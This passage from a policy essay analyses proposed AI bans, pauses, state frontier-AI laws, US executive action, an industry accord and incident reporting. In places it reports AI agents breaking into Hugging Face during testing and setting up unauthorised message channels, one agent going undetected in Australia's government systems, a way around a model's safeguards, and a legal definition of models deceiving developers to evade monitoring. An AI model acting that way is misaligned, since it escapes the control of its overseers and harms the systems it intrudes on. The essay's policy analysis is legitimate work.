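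ControlAI's draft British law has a simpler gap, because it doesn't apply to activities carried out wholly outside the country. A company could therefore move the work and its staff abroad. ControlAI plainly intends the draft as a first step towards a treaty, and it makes little sense without one.

### Lost benefits

*Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that a ban would halt scientific progress when AI is already producing breakthroughs in medicine, materials and climate research. Miotti replies that his ban would leave those uses alone. That is convincing for a specialised program that designs proteins, but less so for general models, because training that improves a model's programming or planning tends to improve its hacking too. A pause could also do harm, as the nuclear closures did, if it kept better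 defensive tools from hospitals while attackers used stolen or foreign models.

The length of the ban matters more to this objection than to the others. At the earlier illustrative figure of 5 million lives lost per year of delay, removing a 10% risk of killing 8 billion people would justify up to 160 years of delay, and removing a 1% risk would justify up to 16. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could therefore support a long pause and still oppose a permanent ban. The 2025 statement meets this objection because its prohibition ends when scientists and the public are satisfied. The American ban on superintelligence has no such condition, so it would last until Congress repealed or amended it.

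### What happens when a pause ends

A pause on training doesn't necessarily stop companies from buying chips or improving their algorithms. If they keep doing both, they could train a far more powerful model as soon as the pause ends, and society would have to adapt to one large jump in capability instead of several smaller ones.

The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give show how large the jump could be. Chips improve by about 1.5 times a year for the same money, spending on them grows 2.5 times, and algorithms improve 3 times:

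1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 times a year, or about 127 times over two years

If chips alone accumulated, the figure would be about 14 times. The jump would produce a model roughly as powerful as the one developers would have built without the pause, but they would lose the experience of testing the models in between. That loss would be serious if Amodei is right that researchers learn about dangerous behaviour mainly by studying models capable of it.

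The estimate is probably too high, because investors would spend less on chips that companies weren't allowed to use fully. Legislators could also limit the jump by restricting data centres as well as training, as Sanders's March bill would, or by ending the pause in stages, with each larger model allowed only after the previous one had passed its tests. The Sanders–Casar bill would add a federal review between the pause and the next release, which helps if reviewers can block the release. The 2023 letter had no equivalent, and if companies had followed it, they might have spent six months preparing bigger training runs.

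### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In November, Casar began promoting a smaller bill. On X he wrote "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, he posted this a day after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Casar told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against unchecked self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. In September, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had announced plans for at least a temporary ban on AI that improves itself and changes its own objectives without human input (Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*).

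Recursive self-improvement fits the argument for a ban better than a general measure of intelligence does, because it is the process that could make progress too fast for people to correct mistakes. Banning it would leave developers free to sell models and improve them with human researchers. The restriction would still be severe, because the leading companies are openly trying to automate research, and a company that gave this up would fall behind any rival that didn't.

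It is hard to say when AI help with research becomes automation. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and few legislators want to outlaw programming assistants. Reason notes that the Sanders–Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. ControlAI's draft tries to set a limit by treating AI as too autonomous if it shapes the aims or methods of the research without a person approving them before each important stage. An inspector could check this from a company's records. But a manager might satisfy the rule by approving every plan without reading it, and that becomes more tempting as the AI gets faster than the manager.

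### Should legislators act while people are frightened?

Miotti called the outcry after Coxon's resignation "a prime opportunity" to start banning superintelligence. He writes that within three days of the warning, more than 70 members of the British Parliament from several parties had asked the prime minister to adopt ControlAI's bill. Sobel called the danger "an early warning shot; we may not get many more". In November, Common Dreams reported that Hinton thought Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

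Critics expect laws written in alarm to be bad. Raus thinks the proposals rest on "flimsy metrics and emotional speculation". The bills give his view some support. Sanders and Casar first published a definition that covered AI merely equal to humans, then narrowed it 20 days later. In ControlAI's draft, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring required precautions refers to the wrong subsection. A committee could quickly correct that reference, but resolving the dispute over precursor traits would take much more work.

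However, September's panic only partly explains the two bills. ControlAI had written its draft before Coxon spoke, and Sanders had been asking for a moratorium on data centres since March. In Kingdon's account, proposals usually exist before the event that draws attention to them. This preparation gives legislators time to improve a text, but they may not have done so here.

History gives more reason to worry about bad drafting than about repeal. Congress renewed the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers several times, and the last of them lapsed only in 2020. The Superfund law is still in force, and Germany completed its nuclear phase-out. Biden's executive order on AI was easier to undo because a president can cancel an order without a vote in Congress. These cases are famous partly because the laws lasted, so they can't show how often laws passed in alarm survive. But they suggest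 that a badly drafted statute may stay in force for decades if it has no expiry date.

Temporary measures can also last longer than planned. In October 2014, after accidents in government laboratories, the United States paused federal funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, once they had a new system for reviewing such experiments. The Sanders–Casar pause would also last until officials had written rules, but they would first have to set up a department. A government that opposed AI could prolong the pause by delaying the rules, and one that favoured AI could end it by writing weak rules.

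Waiting for calm could produce a worse law. Greg Jensen, an investment chief at the hedge fund Bridgewater, told Bloomberg that governments probably won't do anything until AI starts killing people. If he is right, legislators who wait for this alarm to fade would write their law after a disaster, when they would be more frightened and have less time. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence of danger appears. Legislators could pass a pause written this way while attention is high, and it would impose little burden until it was activated. Someone would still have to decide when to activate it, and AI companies would hold most of the evidence needed for that decision.

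## Can oversight short of a ban answer the alarm?

Governments can make AI developers test their models, report accidents and admit outside inspectors while leaving them free to build more capable systems. By December 2026 the United States had several measures of this kind, though Congress had passed none of them. All the binding measures predate the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and the measure that public alarm did most to bring about carries no penalties.

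### Three state laws

California's SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of experts what to do instead. SB 53 follows their June 2025 report, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than the vetoed bill. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI.

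New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a final, amended version in March 2026. Illinois's legislature had passed SB 315 by May 29, 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, three days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. All three laws therefore predate the July alarm. They came from years of expert warnings and from states borrowing one another's text. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

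All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main differences between the laws.

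| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
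| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These fines are tiny for the largest developers. New York's were originally ten times higher, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. According to NDTV Profit (2026), OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year in September, which is about $133,000 a minute:

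$1 million ÷ $133,000 ≈ 7.5 minutes of revenue

A large company is more likely to comply to protect its reputation, or to avoid giving legislators a reason to pass something stricter.

The laws also let each company write its own framework, and they penalise it for breaking its promises, so a company that promises little runs little risk of a penalty. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its real safety policy separate. Illinois's auditors will be able to report whether a company follows its framework, but they can't make it adopt a better one.

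It is doubtful that any of the three laws would have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face incident. Only SB 53 was in force at the time, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the incident to argue for better reporting rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows where the difficulty lies. Under it, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

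- someone steals or alters a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Nobody died or was injured in July. A lawyer might argue that the definition's last clause applies, because the agents had found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, but would have to prove both the deception and the higher risk. New York's definition is nearly the same.

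### Washington's turn in June

The Trump administration took office promising not to interfere with the AI industry, but on June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and then to design a framework through which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days for the review. The final order allows 30, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*.

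One AI risk event, a demonstration of capability in the spring, probably did lead to this order. In April Anthropic restricted its model Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skill, and Amodei wrote in June that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". The demonstration seems to have alarmed officials and security specialists more than the public.

On June 12, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department acted against two newer Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, because the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department used export controls, the rules on what Americans may supply to foreigners, to impose what the Brennan Center (2026) describes as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models. They returned on July 1, after 19 days, according to the legal publication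 Lawfare.

In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could not fix the flaw in the way the government demanded, because a model that can repair insecure code has to be able to find what is wrong with it. He added that older models could find the same weaknesses. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was motivated less by fear of the model than by a feud with Anthropic over military uses of AI. Outsiders can't easily judge either claim, because the government had published no standard for the models to meet.

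OpenAI then confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

Many observers concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) did so later. A developer that has seen the government take a rival's best product off the market will probably treat a "voluntary" review as compulsory.

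The argument is convincing about the order's effect, even though the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But a proper licensing law would normally give companies published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

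Release controls also did not prevent the July incident. About two weeks after OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, one of the GPT-5.6 models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. The other model was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each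 company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes any problems

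Alarm clearly helped to produce the accord. The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and the promise about unintended access responds directly to the summer's break-ins. The accord's other promises were less new, since the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

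The first layer covers training as well as use, so it applies to accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which the state laws largely do not cover. But a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

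The accord also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. If a company can choose, pay and replace its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Illinois's law at least forbids financial ties between the two and any payment that depends on the result. Auditors using different methods may also produce reports that nobody can compare, whereas the nuclear industry's inspection body, INPO, could embarrass a badly run plant because it graded all the plants itself.

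CNA (2026) reports that the administration and the companies set deadlines on December 3. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The deadlines are useful because they give journalists and legislators specific commitments to ask about. They would be more useful if the companies had also agreed to publish the auditors' findings.

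Experts disagreed about the accord as soon as it appeared. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when hacking incidents will have greater consequences as models improve. Both could be right if Congress later turns the accord's four layers into law, a step the signatories acknowledged "may make sense" over time.

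### A shutdown bill and a speed limit

The AI Kill Switch Act came sooner after an event than any other measure. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled it in the House one day after OpenAI's July disclosure. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Bills usually take more than a day to write, so the idea probably predates the disclosure.

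A shutdown duty would address only a small part of what went wrong, though it is hard to object to. OpenAI took about a week to discover the agents inside Hugging Face and could not have switched them off before then. On September 20, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the training run continued for hours, so the company needed faster decisions more than a switch. A developer also could not shut down a stolen copy of a model running on someone else's computers.

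Amodei signed the accord in September, and at the end of November he proposed something much more demanding. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before releasing it, and also when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
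2. A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk were unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would get access like an employee's.
4. After a large advance in capability, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to help build a more capable one. The regulator could extend the wait.
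5. Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capabilities, and the authorities could stop training or deployment if a developer fell short.

Amodei had already argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. That proposal was about deployment, but the November version also covers training and internal use, where most of the summer's accidents happened. The accidents probably led him to widen a plan he already had.

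The waiting period is the newest part, and Anthropic is already testing a 14-day version. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A fixed wait slows AI research proportionally more as the research gets faster. If each model helped to build the next and this took ten weeks, a 60-day wait would lengthen each round from 70 days to 130, a little less than double. If automation later cut the work to one week, each round would take 67 days instead of 7, almost ten times as long.

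However, the wait limits the number of rounds and not the size of each advance. A company could also carry on research with its previous model in the meantime. Even if the work took no time at all, a 60-day wait would still allow:

365 ÷ 60 ≈ 6 rounds a year

With ten-week rounds and no wait, the company in the example completes about five rounds. This supports the view of Andrew Yoon, of the safety group CivAI, that the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes both Yoon and Casar, who still wants the ban he proposed with Sanders. A 90-day wait would allow about four rounds, which is one reason the choice between 60 and 90 days matters. The regulator's power to extend the wait matters too.

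Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, likes much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have supported was an industry draft in October. By his account, it would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Such lobbying fits the charge of regulatory capture better than the essay does. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

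A regulator with the power to block models would also need to review them as fast as developers release them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal testing scheme in which the government's evaluators could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Google released four models in less than two months that autumn. If each had needed a 30-day review, the evaluators would have been reviewing more than two Google models at a time on average. With five companies releasing models at that rate, the average would be more than ten.

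Testing may also miss the dangers that matter most. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to any scheme that treats a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one to the waiting period and the evaluators, which could give people more time and more ways to notice what the tests missed.

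### Do mild rules lead to stricter ones?

Supporters of moderate oversight say it preserves AI's benefits and legislators can tighten it as they learn more. Amodei used to think detailed rules written before anyone understood the risks would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, so that evidence from them could guide later legislation.

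The state laws give this argument some support. California passed a light law after rejecting a heavier one, New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois added audits. Passing one law didn't stop states from passing another. But New York also cut the RAISE Act's fines by 90% before the act took effect, so revision can also weaken a law.

Critics on the other side fear that a mild measure uses up the political opportunity for a stronger one. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, argue that weak regulation can be as harmful as none because it makes business as usual look legitimate. Their example is facial recognition. When campaigners wanted to ban police from using it, technology companies began to say they favoured regulation, and Washington State passed a Microsoft-backed law that was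 much weaker than a ban. They particularly fear a federal law that requires some disclosure but stops states from requiring more.

Whether legislators can tighten a mild rule depends partly on whether it overrides other rules. A federal minimum would let New York or Illinois keep experimenting, while a federal maximum would end the process that produced the three state laws. Amodei says he wants a minimum in most areas, but the bill that Bullock describes would have overridden some state laws.

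The next few months will test the critics' fear. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and their leaders have called for a bill to address anxieties about AI, though Trump may not welcome it (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The accord's deadlines fall in the same weeks. Companies could point to their new auditors and committees as evidence that no law is needed. Legislators could equally copy the four layers into a bill, add penalties, and ask the companies why they object to a duty they have already accepted.

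### Would oversight keep out small firms?

The opposite complaint is that oversight protects the companies it is meant to restrain. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha worries that large developers can hire lawyers, auditors and former regulators while smaller ones struggle with the cost. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also objects that it would give officials a kill switch over AI without doing anything to keep them honest.

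The state laws largely avoid the first problem because their heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue. If an audit cost $5 million, an invented figure, that would be 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold and about 0.007% for one that earns $70 billion. The smaller company could still afford the audit, and a start-up below the threshold wouldn't need one.

This protection for small companies may not last. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future. Better algorithms will also let increasingly capable models fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, as they would with any fixed limit on computing power. Legislators would then have to either lower the threshold and burden smaller firms, or leave dangerous models unregulated.

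Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is harder to answer. The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that officials can remove a product within hours without publishing a standard, and some observers suspected a political motive. Amodei's June proposal would limit the blocking power to four dangers (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes these worse) and include protection against favouritism. Even someone who distrusts regulators has a reason to prefer a statute with written limits like these to the present arrangement.

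### How incident reports turn shocks into evidence

Public alarm depends on which accidents become known and how frightening they sound. A reporting system also collects the less frightening ones, so regulators can see whether a kind of failure is becoming more common. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

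Anthropic's review of its own tests after the July disclosure shows what such a system could produce. It found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or one in about 47,000. Three incidents are too few to give a precise rate. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 16,000 and one in 230,000. Reports from every developer would narrow this range, and a regulator could compare one year with the next. But the reports would have to include the number of runs as well as the number of accidents. Otherwise a company that tests more, or searches its records more carefully, would look more dangerous.

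A reporting system that counts only deaths and disasters would collect almost nothing until it was too late to help. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". This duty seems to have worked better in July than the American ones, because OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters because companies that expect to be punished for reporting accidents have a reason not to look for them.

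New York could correct its narrow definition without another law. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements by regulation. The office could require developers to report near misses, such as an agent that escapes a test environment without hurting anyone.

The public will still learn about incidents slowly. New York's first summary of anonymised reports is due from January 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029. Illinois also exempts individual reports from its freedom of information law. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be candid, but victims need to know quickly that an agent has been in their systems. A good scheme would therefore require companies to notify victims promptly as well as report confidentially to the state.

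Amodei welcomes White House steps towards an incident reporting hotline with China. The hotline would serve much the same purpose as the duty to warn in the first Chernobyl treaty.

### Preparing the rest of society

All these measures act on developers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the most neglected defence is the resilience of everyone else. A resilient hospital, bank or government agency can withstand an attack or accident and recover from it, whichever model caused it.

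Their argument depends on a forecast that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how soon AI transforms society. They also see AI improving faster at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, than at open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. If they are right, there is time to reform institutions, and a government that concentrates on stopping superintelligence may neglect more ordinary dangers.

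The summer's incidents show that resilience is uneven. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did, but Australia's government missed an OpenAI agent for months and was then slow to pass OpenAI's report upward. Better detection and a clear chain of responsibility would have helped in Australia, whatever one believes about superintelligence. They would also help against foreign and downloadable models, which American audits may never cover.

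Resilience has been less prominent in the political response than bans, switches and accords, perhaps because it consists of thousands of small improvements rather than a single measure that politicians can publicly sign. It also moves much of the cost from developers to the people their models might harm, unless governments tax the companies or hold them liable. In June, before the alarm, Anthropic (2026) proposed combining duties for developers with public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

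The case for resilience is weakest if AI research is soon automated. Hospitals and water companies take years to replace old computer systems, so they could fall behind models that improve every few weeks. Preparation would not protect people from a superintelligence that can defeat every defence. Someone who fears that outcome still has a reason to want resilience against weaker systems, but would also want to limit how fast AI develops, so that defences are ready before the models that can break them.
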